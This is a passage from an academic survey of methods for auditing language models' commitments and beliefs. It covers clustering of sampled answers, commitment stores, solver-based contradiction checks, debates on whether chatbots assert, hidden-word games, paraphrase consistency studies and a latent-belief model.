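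Even a perfect judge will miss meanings that don't appear in the sampled outputs. If a model affirms some content in one output out of twenty, about 60 per cent of samples of ten will contain no example of it. McCabe and colleagues found that entropy computed from ten outputs was, on average, lower than entropy computed from a hundred. To correct for this, they adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *n* outputs fall into *k* clusters, and *f*₁ of those clusters have a single member, the basic estimate of the total number of meanings is *kn*/(*n* − *f*₁). Ten outputs in clusters of six, two, one and one give 4 × 10/8 = 5, which suggests that one meaning has not yet appeared. However, a judge that wrongly splits off oddly worded answers also creates clusters with one member, which would raise the estimate of how many meanings are missing.

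### Automated commitment stores

Clustering compares many answers to one question, whereas keeping a commitment store requires recognising when two items in a conversation are the same. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They built a debating platform on Prakken's rules and ran 192 debates on it about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Thirteen students and nine model-based systems took part.

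After each turn, a model labels every sentence as one of six moves: a claim, a supporting reason, a request for reasons, a neutral question, a concession or a retraction. The program then updates the speaker's store of commitments. Before adding a claim, it uses a model to check whether the sentence is "already in or semantically similar to" the existing commitments, and discards the claim if it is. After a possible retraction, it uses a model to identify any sentences the speaker has withdrawn, and deletes them from the store. A debater loses if she retracts her opening claim or concedes her opponent's.

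The redundancy check conflates entailment with similarity, which an auditor should keep separate. The paper describes the check as a test of whether the store already entails the new claim, but the prompt tests for similarity. Suppose a debater claims that hospitals should charge tourists, and later that they should charge everyone. The second claim resembles the first but goes much further. If the judge labels them similar, the program discards the stronger claim, and the opponent can no longer hold the debater to it. If the judge misses a paraphrase, the store contains the same claim twice, and retracting one copy may leave the other in place.

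Crowdworkers who compared extracts from the debates found the models more persuasive, and all nine systems ranked above every student. The ranking by wins and losses under the formal rules put a student first and five students in the top ten. However, each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, so a model that seldom recognised its own concessions would seldom lose. The ranking therefore doesn't establish that the students argued more logically.

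Robinson and colleagues tested only one step of that bookkeeping, the labeling of moves, on sixty sentences. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The average over the six moves was between 0.60 and 0.62. Much of the error came from confusing requests for reasons with neutral questions, which is fairly harmless because neither changes a store. But the best model still scored only 0.74 to 0.76 on the other four moves, which are the ones that add or delete commitments. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the redundancy check or the retraction check. An auditor who wanted to use such a store as evidence of what a model had committed itself to would have to measure both first.

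### Checking commitments with a solver

A store can contain claims that cannot all be true. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) detect this in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* by translating answers into logical formulas and passing them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Their benchmark contains 390 case files, such as meeting schedules and access rules, each with bundles of related questions. The model labels the statement in each question as entailed by the file, contradicted by it, or unknown. A language model then turns the label into a formula. If *q* stands for the statement, "entailed" adds *q*, "contradicted" adds ¬*q* and "unknown" adds nothing.

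In one of their examples, a model first answers that two meetings may overlap (*o*) and later that the room stays within its capacity (*c*). The case file implies that an overlap would exceed the capacity, so the solver has three formulas that cannot all be true: *o* → ¬*c*, *o*, and *c*. The solver identifies a set of conflicting commitments, and the program prompts the model to revise them with as little change as possible. Here the model can change its first answer to "unknown", which leaves the remaining formulas consistent.

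For DeepSeek-R1, the share of bundles whose answers could all be true rose from 0.56 to 0.94, and the average over five models rose from 0.52 to 0.91. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on single questions rose only from 0.80 to 0.85, so a model can answer most questions correctly and still contradict itself in almost half of the bundles. A majority vote over twenty samples per question brought its accuracy to 0.86 but left the share of consistent bundles at 0.63, because each question is voted on independently.

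A model could score perfectly on consistency by answering "unknown" to everything, since "unknown" commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues checked for this, and the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. The translation into formulas is a bigger concern. Two annotators judged about 93 per cent of the formulas correct, although the sample sizes in the accuracy table do not match those in the text. If the errors are independent, a bundle of five formulas has about a 70 per cent chance (0.93⁵) of being entirely correct. The paper reports that every faulty translation made the program fall back on "unknown". It is hard to see why this should always happen, because a formula that leaves something out is usually easier to satisfy, and the solver would then find no contradiction.

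The solver is highly reliable, but it works only on symbols. If one answer produces the formula *p* and another, which denies the same thing in different words, produces ¬*q*, the solver will find them consistent. The translating model, together with simple text matching for names and negations, therefore has to identify *p* and *q* as the same beforehand. This works tolerably in the benchmark because each question supplies the statement and the model only accepts it, rejects it or abstains. When users ask a chatbot about assisted dying in their own words, there is no list of supplied statements, so the auditor again has to compare the contents of the answers.

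### Extracting claims from a conversation

Before a program can compare the claims in a long answer, it has to separate them. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the image audit of the same name) uses a language model to break each turn of a conversation into single claims. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" it extracts one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant didn't know. It checks each claim against a reference document and a running list of earlier claims. People find separating claims manageable but not trivial. When three linguistics students corrected lists that a model had drafted, any two students' lists overlapped by 75 per cent on average.

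Unlike a commitment store, the running list keeps only opinions and claims that the program has verified, and drops claims that the document contradicts or does not support. That makes sense for checking facts. But a speaker is also committed to her false claims, and an auditor could not use the list to hold a model to them.

Cutting a conversation into separate claims also removes information that a judge needs. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later that its brother lives in the city. Taken separately, the claims might concern two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one. They tested this on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. As the judge, GPT-5 found 15 per cent of the contradictions when it was given only the extracted claims and 86 per cent when it was also given the conversation.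 Its F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.86. All five models they tested improved, though GPT-4o's F1 rose only from 0.73 to 0.82.

The list of claims was still useful alongside the conversation. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50, while GPT-5 lost only one point. GPT-5 did slightly better (0.89) when it read the whole dialogue and gave a verdict without extracting claims. As judges improve, the best reason to extract claims may be to give people a list they can check, rather than to make the verdicts more accurate.

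### What the judges ignore

Most of these tools are designed to check whether answers to factual questions agree, and to ignore anything irrelevant to that. The clustering prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the judge to disregard hedges, and its example groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with the unhedged statement. This is sensible for factual questions, but someone who says "I guess assisted dying should be legal" has arguably made a weaker commitment than someone who says it must be. An auditor who uses the same prompt will record the two as one commitment.

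Software can also lose the conditions attached to an answer. Two-way entailment should distinguish "legal" from "legal if two doctors agree", but Salla and colleagues prompt their translator for the "key atom" of an answer, and the translation could easily keep only "legal". Converting an answer into a list of claims also removes almost all of its emphasis. Two outputs may contain the same arguments for and against assisted dying, while one has nine paragraphs on the risks and a single sentence on the benefits. Their lists would be identical, even though most readers would come away with different impressions of the model's position.

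The instructions given to a judge are also often unclear about how much detail counts. *Calibrated?* (2026) has a model group medical answers together if they recommend the same drug or the same class of drug, and keep them apart if they recommend different drugs. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so the model is told both to group them and to keep them apart. According to the paper, several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* treats "the early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning, which is fair for marking a quiz but ignores a distinction that matters in medieval history. Anyone who measures a judge's accuracy against human labels has already decided such cases one way.

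The judge may also share the habits of the model under test. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), each model judges whether its own answers are equivalent to the reference answers. The paper lists this as a limitation and also rescores the same answers with a model from another company. The problem is harder to spot in work on political topics. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which a model gives unusually uniform answers that differ from those of other models. They flag such cases for a person to review and draw no conclusions about what the model believes. GPT-4o was one of the five models they audited, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini grouped the answers. If both models use "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" interchangeably, GPT-4o-mini will group answers that many readers would consider different positions.

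How strictly the judge groups outputs can change the results of such an audit considerably. Min and colleagues took six outputs per prompt and flagged only cases with an entropy of 0.3 or less. By the formula above, a five-to-one split has an entropy of 0.45, so a case could qualify only if the judge put all six outputs in the same cluster. The judge would have removed a real case from the list by wrongly separating one output, and could have added a false case by wrongly merging one.

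Researchers can run a second judge from another developer on the same outputs and have people read the pairs on which the two judges disagree. This costs little and would expose many biases specific to one family of models. But different developers train their models on largely the same web pages, so both judges may miss the same distinction. People should therefore also read a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree.

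## Sampled outputs and the missing act of assertion

Suppose the software has worked perfectly, and an auditor knows that fourteen outputs have one content and six have the opposite. She still can't say how many commitments the system has, because an output doesn't necessarily create one. People usually create commitments by assertion, which means putting a statement forward as true. Philosophers disagree about whether language models ever assert anything. Even if they do, the auditor has to decide which of a model's many possible outputs count as assertions.

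### One speaker, one act

When a doctor tells a patient on Tuesday that a lump is harmless, she makes one assertion, and the patient can later ask her to stand by it. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, we expect her to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. If she repeats the claim on Wednesday, she has made two assertions but has only one commitment. If she says the opposite instead, we can ask her whether she has changed her mind.

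A sampled output is harder to count. A user who dislikes an answer can often press a button to regenerate it. The software then removes the answer, and the model produces another from the same context. The new answer isn't a change of mind, because the old one is no longer in the context. An operator can also run the model on the same question a thousand times in parallel. Some runs may produce a yes and others a no, and neither answer comes first.

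A transcript does not show who wrote the words in it. Some services let developers write lines of a conversation and label them as the assistant's. The model continues from these lines as it would from its own output, since both are text in its context. If a developer inserts "I believe assisted dying should remain illegal" and then asks why, the model may well give reasons. In that case the model wrote the reasons but not the opinion, though the transcript labels both as the assistant's.

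### The case that models assert

Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and people use them because they often succeed. Williams and Bayne take this as one reason to think that some outputs are assertions, since many theories hold that assertions aim at truth. They also point out that we object when a chatbot invents a fact in answer to a question, but not in a short story we asked for. We seem to assume that only the answer presents something as a fact. Chatbots also meet fairly well the expectations we have of a doctor who makes a claim, since they usually defend their claims and withdraw them when corrected.

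*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) discusses another argument, from Freiman and Miller. When an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight is late, she asserts it. If a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, passengers learn the same thing in the same way, which suggests that the computer's announcement is an assertion too. But people also learn things that nobody has asserted. Almotahari suggests that a language model may be more like a reliable clock, since we can learn from a clock that it is noon even though the clock doesn't assert it.

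Cappelen and Dever suspect that theories of assertion follow the human case too closely, and predict that a more abstract theory would cover machines. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, makes a similar complaint about theories of communication that follow Paul Grice, who explained conversation through speakers' intentions and cooperation. But as Williams and Bayne point out, Cappelen and Dever do not supply the more abstract theory, so we can't yet check whether it would be better than existing theories.

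### Something short of assertion

Williams and Bayne themselves think chatbots make "proto-assertions". They compare a chatbot to a toddler who is asked what she did today and answers "zoo!". She may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea of what her listener knows or of the standards adults apply to each other's claims. Yet she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. On this view, the capacity to assert develops gradually, and a chatbot, like a toddler, has some of it.

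Freiman and Miller's older term, "quasi-assertion", covers machine outputs that people have designed to resemble human testimony and that meet similar standards of accuracy. It includes the date printed on a photograph. Williams and Bayne want a narrower category, because a camera can't explain or defend the date.

Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, since a person has either made a bet or not. The toddler example answers this fairly well, because it is hard to believe that children acquire the whole capacity in an afternoon. But it doesn't help the auditor count assertions. The child said "zoo!" once, however close that comes to an assertion, and we can't rewind her and get "farm!" instead. The concept of proto-assertion describes what kind of act an output might be, but it leaves open whether twenty regenerated answers are twenty such acts.

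### The case that they do not

One argument against machine assertion is that asserting something requires intending to say it. Ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand would not have asserted it, because they did not mean to say anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding to say something, which may or may not match what you believe. If models neither decide nor believe, they can't assert. Almotahari also denies that models assert, but thinks this argument doesn't settle the matter. A defender could accept it, call the outputs quasi-assertions, and maintain that they pass on information in the same way as human assertions. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne add that models may have internal states that function in some ways like beliefs and intentions, which researchers would have to investigate by studying the network's internals.

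Butlin and Viebahn tie assertion to accountability, arguing that a speaker can assert only if listeners can sanction her. For this, listeners must be able to track her reliability, she must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for her. They accept that users can track a chatbot's reliability, and that training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to this tracking. But they see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot, which they compare to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button marked "wrong". Fenoglio holds on similar grounds that outputs commit a model to nothing.

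Williams and Bayne reply that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, yet we correct her and she learns from it. Their reply supports treating sanction as a matter of degree. It is less helpful to a customer with a complaint, who wants somebody to bear the consequences of a false statement, because correcting a model doesn't make anyone bear them.

Almotahari's own argument is about respect. A cooperative speaker takes her listener's goals into account when she decides what to say, and he thinks that in a joint activity this kind of respect creates a duty to return it. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk off while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser while it is answering. He infers that the chatbot has no such respect for you, so it can't speak cooperatively. Since he reserves "assertion" for the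 way cooperative speakers pass on knowledge, he concludes that it can't assert.

The argument's weak point is the inference from "we owe it nothing" to "it has no respect for us." Almotahari allows that an adult can respect a small child's conversational goals without the child owing the same in return, because the adult is acting as a caretaker. So the fact that we owe an AI system nothing does not by itself show that it has no respect for us. He could answer that adult users are not in a child's position, and that talk between a caretaker and a child isn't fully cooperative anyway. But by his definition, small children who can't speak cooperatively don't assert either, and we still take some notice of what they tell us.

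### The company behind the chatbot

In an example from Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Similarly, a company that deploys a chatbot might be the one asserting what the chatbot says. The customer could then complain to the company, which has a reputation to lose.

The father, however, knew what he wanted his daughter to say, whereas nobody at the company chose the chatbot's answer or even saw it. Williams and Bayne think the proposal fits better when an organisation has endorsed a system's outputs in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose software issues traffic fines. They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A messenger who only reads out a script isn't asserting anything herself, but a chatbot does more than read a script. A messenger who chooses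 her own words makes her own claims about what her employer thinks, so comparing the chatbot to her raises the original question of whether a chatbot can make claims.

Advance endorsement can also commit a company to contradictory positions. If a company endorses whatever its assistant says about assisted dying, and the assistant sometimes favours legalisation and sometimes opposes it, the company has committed itself to both views. It could avoid this by endorsing answers only on subjects where it can check that they agree, such as its own prices and opening hours.

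### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Researchers can therefore use the sentence to test whether a model's judgement depends on the act of assertion as well as the words.

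In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether statements by a speaker called Robin made sense. Each statement added a comment to one of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed". When Robin was speaking sincerely, the models accepted "but that's okay" most often, then "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), then "but it isn't", the same order in which people rank them. When Robin was instead reading the claim from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models wrote out their reasoning first, and by 40 if they did not. Acceptance of "but that's okay" rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the worksheet had not simply made the models more lenient.

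In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues got less encouraging results. They described twelve situations and asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in each. Separately, they gave the model something Robin had said and asked which situation she was likely to be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but does not believe it, like someone who has read an engineers' report that a glass walkway is safe and still expects it to give way. Most models answered that she would deny the claim and would not say Moore's sentence, in line with a rule that people assert only what they believe. But when given Moore's sentence, many of the same models answered that she might well be in that situation. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which, by their own earlier answers, she would not have said it.

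The written reasoning suggests why, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The experiments concern how models judge Robin, so they can't establish whether a model asserts anything when it answers a question. They do weaken one argument that models might make assertions, in which Williams and Bayne infer from how chatbots behave that they probably implicitly grasp the norms of assertion. A model can behave correctly in these cases by recalling a famous example.

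Chatbots sometimes come close to Moore's sentence when they answer a question and add that an AI system has no beliefs. It would be baffling if the doctor said, "The lump is harmless, but I have no beliefs about it." If users are not baffled when a chatbot says this kind of thing, perhaps they are treating its answer more like Robin's worksheet than like her own word.

### Twenty questions

The game of twenty questions illustrates a difference between a person's statement and a model's output. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) imagines a user playing this game with a chatbot, which is told to think of an object without naming it. A human player would pick something, such as a coin, and answer every question about that object. The chatbot can say it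 has picked an object without having done so, then generate each answer to fit the earlier ones in the transcript.

Suppose a model playing twenty questions has said that the object isn't alive, is made of metal and fits in a pocket. The object could still be a coin, a key or a thimble. If the model now says that the object isn't round, that rules out the coin and the thimble and leaves the key, though nothing had singled out the key before. Shanahan and colleagues describe the remaining objects as "in superposition", meaning that the model maintains a range of possibilities and each answer narrows it.

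The user can test this by giving up and asking what the object was. The chatbot says "a key". The user regenerates that one answer, and this time the chatbot may say "a paper clip", which fits everything it said earlier just as well. If it had settled on a key at the start, it would have said "a key" both times. So "I have thought of an object" looks like a report of something the chatbot has done, but the chatbot may not have done it. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix, since the chatbot could write the object down in notes hidden from the user or put it in the visible conversation in encoded form.

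### Games with a hidden target

Checking a model's answers for contradictions is not enough to show whether it has chosen the thing they are about. In one task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model is supposed to pick a secret word from a list, and it loses if any of its answers contradicts an earlier one. A model that hasn't picked a word can still win, as long as at least one word on the list fits all its answers.

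In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps the same target throughout a guessing game. They gave the model ten numbers or ten things, told it to choose one secretly as the target, and had a second model ask it questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked for the target in the copy, so that the main game continued undisturbed. GPT-4o changed its reported target at 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent with things, and it changed at least once in every game. Yet the model that checked GPT-4o's answers to the questions found no contradictions in them.

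Random sampling does not explain most of these changes, because Luo and colleagues set the randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The most likely answer changed as the conversation grew. They describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs, which assumes that there was a target to drift away from. On Shanahan's account, there may never have been one, and the side branch may have produced a new choice each time. Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model to keep its reported target steady. This cut the changes from 37 to 14 per cent of turns, but the model's answers still contained contradictions in every game.

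Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a chatbot with no private memory can't properly play games like Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "late", and the player guesses M. A host who chose "game" must fill in the letter, and one who chose "late" must reject the guess. But the transcript is the same in both cases, so a model with no other input has the same probability of filling in the letter, which can't be right for both words.

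The proof assumes that the host might have chosen either word. A model that always plays "game" would need no memory, because it could arrive at the same word again at every turn. Its answers would be as consistent as those of a host who had privately chosen a word, even though it had never made such a choice.

Baldelli and colleagues ran fifty games for each combination of model and method, stopping each game after four turns. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the model for its word. In other copies, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the board, and one was the word the model had given in the first copy. A model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the rest. They also ran a version in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

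| Method | Hangman, games passed | Diagnosis, games passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover four models from two families. Models that write out hidden reasoning could choose a word there, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning, including the choice, after each turn. A private note usually solves the problem in Hangman. In the diagnosis game, however, one of the four models stayed below 21 per cent whatever Baldelli and colleagues gave it, so having somewhere to keep a secret is not always enough. A student practising with such a model as the patient might never notice that the illness had changed.

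These games exaggerate the problem, because any word will do as the secret. If you ask a model for the capital of France and regenerate the answer, you will nearly always get Paris, even though the model no more selected Paris beforehand than it did the key. Its answer on assisted dying may vary more than its answer about France but less than the secret word, and regenerating it is a way to find out.

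### Twenty regenerations

A user asks whether assisted dying should be legal and receives an answer in favour. An auditor then regenerates the answer twenty times in the same context. Fourteen answers favour legalisation and six oppose it. Whether this makes the model inconsistent depends on what the auditor treats as the unit of commitment.

| Unit | What she records | Is the model inconsistent? |
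|---|---|---|
| Each output | 14 commitments in favour, 6 against | Yes, if all twenty have the same holder |
| The distribution of outputs | One endorsement rate, about 70 per cent | It has not contradicted itself, but its answers are unreliable |
| The output a user relied on | One commitment, A | Not on this evidence |

If each output counts as a commitment, the number of commitments depends on how many answers the auditor generates. Six of her twenty answers oppose legalisation, and 84 of the 190 possible pairs conflict. If she regenerates the answer two hundred times, she can expect about sixty commitments against legalisation, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody else has read the answers. Someone who thinks that models assert in the ordinary way would naturally count each output, but a doctor doesn't acquire commitments because somebody has worked out what else she might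 have said.

The distribution does not have this defect, since more samples only make the estimate of the rate more precise. The auditor also needs it to predict what users will read. At a rate of 70 per cent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least two of ten users who ask the question separately will get opposite answers. However, a rate isn't something anybody has said. It also differs from the opinion that assisted dying should probably be legal, because a person who thought so could say "probably" every time, whereas this model may argue firmly for legalisation in fourteen answers and firmly against it in six. The rate is evidence for or against attributing a belief, but it is hard to see how a user could hold anyone to it.

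One option is to count an answer as a commitment only when a user receives it and relies on it. Suppose a user receives answer A, which supports legalisation, and quotes it in a letter to her member of parliament. She can then hold someone to A. The auditor's twenty answers are more like test results than statements, so the six that oppose legalisation do not conflict with anything she was told. If a second user received and relied on an answer against legalisation, the two commitments would conflict, provided that they had the same holder. This criterion fits the view that the company holds the commitments, since its customers act on what they receive. It would be a strange account of human assertion, because a liar whom nobody believes has still asserted something, but for a model it has the advantage of picking out the outputs that can do harm.

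Reliance also gives the user some control over what the model is committed to. If she wants an answer against legalisation and will ask up to five times, she has an 83 per cent chance of getting one. She could then rely on that answer and complain when another user shows her the opposite. Before deciding whether her complaint is fair, the auditor should find out how many answers she discarded.

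## Whether one position explains answers to many prompts

An endorsement rate of 70 per cent describes how a model answers one prompt. An auditor needs more evidence to say that the model believes assisted dying should be legal, because a belief should also help predict what the model will write when someone rewords the question, asks for an essay or wants advice on a decision. Researchers have mostly checked this by measuring how well a model's answers to related prompts agree. In 2026 an economist and a computer scientist proposed the harder test of whether a single number, estimated from some of the model's answers, can predict the others.

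### Measuring agreement

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases of the same question, different questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

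To score agreement, they recorded the probability a model gave to each answer under each wording, such as 0.8 for "supports" and 0.2 for "opposes". Call these distributions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ. They found the distribution *C* that lies closest to all of them on average, and took the mean distance from it:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ JS(*C*, *P*ᵢ), where JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*) and *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

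The score is 0 if the probabilities are the same under every wording. With two possible answers its maximum is about 0.46, which a model reaches if it firmly supports euthanasia under half of the wordings and firmly opposes it under the rest. (The formula itself gives 0.216 in this case, and 0.46 is the square root of that, so they presumably took the root.)

Moore and colleagues also asked 165 people questions about controversial American topics, and found that large models were at least as consistent as the people. Across different questions on one topic, the average inconsistency score was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat model Llama 3. But Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to the maximum.

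The comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. A person's answer is treated as 100 per cent yes or 100 per cent no, so anyone who says yes to one wording and no to another gets the maximum score for inconsistency. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55 per cent under one wording and 45 per cent under the other scores only about 0.04, even though its more likely answer also changes. A model that was undecided about everything would therefore look very consistent. This may partly explain why Llama 3 scored better (0.12) before its developer trained it to chat.

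### What newer studies found

Later researchers tested factual questions, where changed answers are easier to detect. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, with the randomness turned off. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, because changes from right to wrong were offset by changes from wrong to right. Yet for up to 23 per cent of questions, the original wording got a different verdict from most of the paraphrases, and up to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting verdicts. Disagreement on the factual questions is probably higher than measured, since Faghih and colleagues graded those answers only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and so counted two different wrong answers as agreement.

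Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions from six well-known tests and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. So one wording may be enough for an auditor to find out which of two models is more accurate, but it is not enough to find out what a model will tell a particular user.

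The length of an answer also matters. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had small models choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone called Emma should make her health status public. From these choices they estimated how highly each model ranked 301 values, including honesty and privacy. They then asked for five, ten or twenty arguments in order of importance, and estimated the ranking again from that order. The two rankings correlated only weakly. Some of this mismatch may come from the method, because a choice and an order of arguments are different kinds of evidence. But the long answers also agreed with each other less on public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas, and the method cannot explain that difference.

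Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested models on personality questionnaires in experiments called PERSIST. They put the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. That seems too strong, since a model that moved its answer by one point in one run out of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.3, and larger models varied less than small ones.

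More surprisingly, Tosato and colleagues found that when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers usually varied more from run to run, although several of the models also became more certain of each answer. Tosato and colleagues explain that a model finds different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different conclusions.

### Two flaws of agreement scores

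Disagreement between answers is evidence of inconsistency only if the questions mean the same thing. Moore and colleagues read 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and threw out three that had changed the meaning. In one pair, the first question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether it is the government's responsibility to offer one. Somebody could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. The risk of mistaking such answers for inconsistency is greater when a score is based on different questions about one topic. For example, a person can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

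Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with a judge model and a two-way entailment check like the one used for clustering outputs. Human readers then agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs asked exactly the same thing. Even small errors add up, though. If 5 per cent of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five of them, then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, of the questions have at least one bad paraphrase. A perfectly consistent model might appear to contradict itself on those questions. Strict filters also leave only the mildest rewordings, and real users will vary their questions more.

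Consistent answers can come from a habit rather than a position. A model that answers "yes" to everything, or always picks the first option on a form, will answer consistently across paraphrases. In the American questions that Moore and colleagues wrote in English, "yes" meant support for the topic 94 per cent of the time when the topic was uncontroversial, but only 65 per cent of the time when it was controversial. A model that always said yes would therefore have seemed to hold steadier views on uncontroversial topics. Moore and colleagues found that chat models were more consistent on those topics, and a habit of saying yes could account for some of the difference. Psychologists guard against this habit by including items on which agreement counts towards the opposite trait, and an auditor can similarly ask about the opposite claim as well.

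A high agreement score can show that a model keeps giving the same answer to the same question, but an auditor cannot use it to predict how the model will answer a different one.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a latent state, an unobserved quantity inferred from many outputs and used to predict others. Any single output may reflect the belief imperfectly. They study three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two groups had the higher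 average result.

For every case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model sixteen prompts. The versions for a patient were as follows.

| Prompts | What the model had to give |
|---|---|
| 1 | The probability that the patient has the disease, as a number |
| 2 | A choice from five phrases ("very unlikely" to "very likely"), and a choice from five ranges of probability |
| 1 | A decision on whether to screen the patient, with no further guidance |
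| 4 | The same decision, with an instruction to screen if the probability is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent |
| 4 | A bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise |
| 4 | A screening decision in which missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as a needless test |

The last three rows describe the same four problems in different ways. If *z* is the probability of disease and the bet wins *r* points or loses one, the expected gain from accepting is *rz* − (1 − *z*). This is positive when *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1), so a bet that wins nine points is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 10 per cent. The instruction to screen at 10 per cent gives the same cut-off, as does counting a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

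Smolin and Wilder then assume that each case has one number *z*, between 0 and 1, which stands for how strongly the model believes that the patient is ill. For each yes-or-no prompt, they relate *z* to the probability of a yes (*a* = 1) by the equation

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

Each prompt has its own α and β. Together they set the threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. The slope β also determines how sharply the answers change around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent. If β is 1, the model says yes 32 per cent of the time at *z* = 0.05 and 69 per cent of the time at *z* = 0.2. If β is 5, it says yes 2 and 98 per cent of the time, respectively. For the prompt that asks for a probability, the model's answers are assumed to scatter around *z* itself, which ties *z* to the ordinary scale of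 probability.

The slope β must be positive. The expected gain from the bet rises with *z*, so anyone who wants to win should become more willing to accept as the disease becomes more likely. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a condition of this kind holds for a wide class of decision-makers, including those who sometimes choose at random. A model with a negative slope would bet on the patients it thought healthy and decline to bet on those it thought ill. We might still predict its choices from *z*, but it would be odd to call *z* its belief that the patient is ill.

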